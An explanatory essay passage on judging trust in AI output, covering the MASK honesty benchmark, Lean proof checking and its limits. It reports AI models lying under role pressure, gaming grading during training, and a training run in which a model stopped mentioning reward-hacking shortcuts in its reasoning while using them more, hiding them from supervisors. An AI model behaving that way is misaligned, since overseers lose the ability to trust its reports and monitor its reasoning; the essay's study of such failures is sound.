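A judge may find that a claim is wrong without showing why the system made it. AI researchers distinguish accuracy from honesty, much as Fricker distinguishes competence from sincerity. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true, and honest if it says what it believes. Ordinary tests of factual knowledge do not separate the two, because a wrong answer could be a mistake or a lie.

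The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, measures a model's accuracy and honesty separately by asking about the same fact in different situations. Neutral questions show what the model believes. Another prompt then pressures the model to say something else, for instance by giving it a role in which the truth would be inconvenient. Comparing the neutral answer with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing it with the answer under pressure measures honesty.

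Suppose two medicines are dangerous together. Researchers ask a model about them neutrally, and then ask it to answer a customer as the manufacturer's sales assistant:

| Neutral answer | Answer as sales assistant | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous | Safe | Yes | No |
| Safe | Safe | No | Yes |
| Safe | Dangerous | No | No |

A model could therefore get a perfect honesty score and be wrong about every pair of medicines. The last row is like Lackey's Bertha, whose lies were true because her beliefs were false.

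The method depends on finding out what the model believes. If its answers in neutral situations vary with the wording of the question, there is no settled belief to compare with. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' beliefs can change as they reason. A model that misled people even in neutral situations would look honest but mistaken. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which is partly why Kumar and Chopra avoided multiple-choice questions.

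Even so, Fricker's presumption of sincerity does not automatically cover AI systems, so a good result on varied and realistic tests would give the pharmacist evidence of sincerity that she otherwise lacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that Google's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. The test result is some evidence that the model will not undermine its supervisors in similar situations, but not that it knows which medicines are safe together.

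### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a supervisor can read it for signs of trouble. If the reasoning for a claim in the guide includes "I can't open this leaflet, so I'll assume it agrees", the pharmacist knows which claim to check. This works only as long as the model keeps writing such things down.

Google accidentally learned how training can stop it. During one training run, a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

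| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Language about shortcuts in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that it did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming rare when they were becoming more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the second may be easier to learn.

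The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the percentages don't measure how often Gemini hides shortcuts. They do show that a model can become less open without lying. A test like MASK, which looks for statements that contradict a model's beliefs, could miss this. Google could measure the unmentioned shortcuts only because it could also detect them in the solutions themselves.

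The pharmacist could cause the same problem with citations. If she marks the system down whenever it writes "I found no study of this pair", it may learn to cite a loosely related study instead. She would do better to penalise the unsupported claims she finds, and not to penalise the system for admitting it found nothing. According to Dragan and Popa, Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave the accident as an example of why.

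### What a proof checker removes from trust

In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument, however long it is. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes the most popular tool, Lean, as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Duede and Davey thought mathematicians could rely on this separate program instead of an opaque model.

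A proof that passes Lean's checker is correct regardless of its author's competence or sincerity. The author could be a habitual liar, or a model that made a thousand wrong guesses before one worked. People can even use Lean when they don't fully trust themselves. Lean (2026), the project behind the language, recounts that the mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with one of his own proofs and still had small doubts about it. In 2020 he challenged others to formalise it.

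A large release of AI-written mathematics shows the difference this makes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, such as a plus instead of a minus, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A sign error is like the false claim about blood thinners. A referee who sampled a tenth of the steps would probably miss it, but Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on it.

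The author's track record also matters much less once a proof has been checked. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it published results on fewer than one in ten. The model's failures on other problems are no reason to doubt a proof that Lean has accepted, though they would be a reason to doubt an unchecked one.

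### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. A 2026 university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns that Lean can otherwise certify the wrong theorem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Someone could write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, forgetting that in Lean these include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement but could never accept a proof of it, so someone would probably notice the mistake.

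Making a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. "Every even prime number greater than ten is divisible by seven" is true because there are no such numbers, so Lean would accept a proof of it. If an author accidentally added an impossible condition to a deep theorem, Lean could also accept a proof that established nothing of interest.

The formal statement may also be correct but cover less than the paper does. Xena reports that, of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that the code did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture,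 which says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to it for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a build report according to which Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample would disprove the conjecture, but the papers claim infinitely many. A reader who hears that "the proof is checked in Lean" should ask which results Lean checked.

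Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Experts have carefully checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions, so a statement that uses only Mathlib's terms may take minutes to read. But the AI company Axiom recently had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that they are right is that the system proved the theorem. This makes sense because a wrong definition would probably make the list incomplete, and then no proof would exist.

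Somebody also has to run the code. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at 13 million lines. The author's machine ran out of memory, and the author would not vouch for the result until Anthropic provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A careful checker runs such code in isolation, since a Lean file is a program and could in theory delete other files. She also looks for extra axioms, because a proof can use one to assume what it is supposed to establish. Lean's kernel can have faults too. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported one that could have let it accept a false proof.

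Most people who hear that Lean accepted a proof will not do any of this. They are relying on testimony again, but it is easier to trust than a chatbot's answer about two medicines, because it concerns one public file that anyone with a large enough computer can run through the checker. Checking is also getting easier, and Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. So a supervisor can now reasonably ask for a checkable proof before reading an AI system's mathematics.

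The hospital could use proof in a limited way. Software that warns about drug interactions might come with a proof that it displays a warning for every pair in its database of dangerous combinations. The pharmacist could then stop testing whether the software misses any of those pairs. But no proof could show that the database is complete, because that depends on what the medicines do in people's bodies. She would still have to read the studies to find out whether a missing pair is safe.
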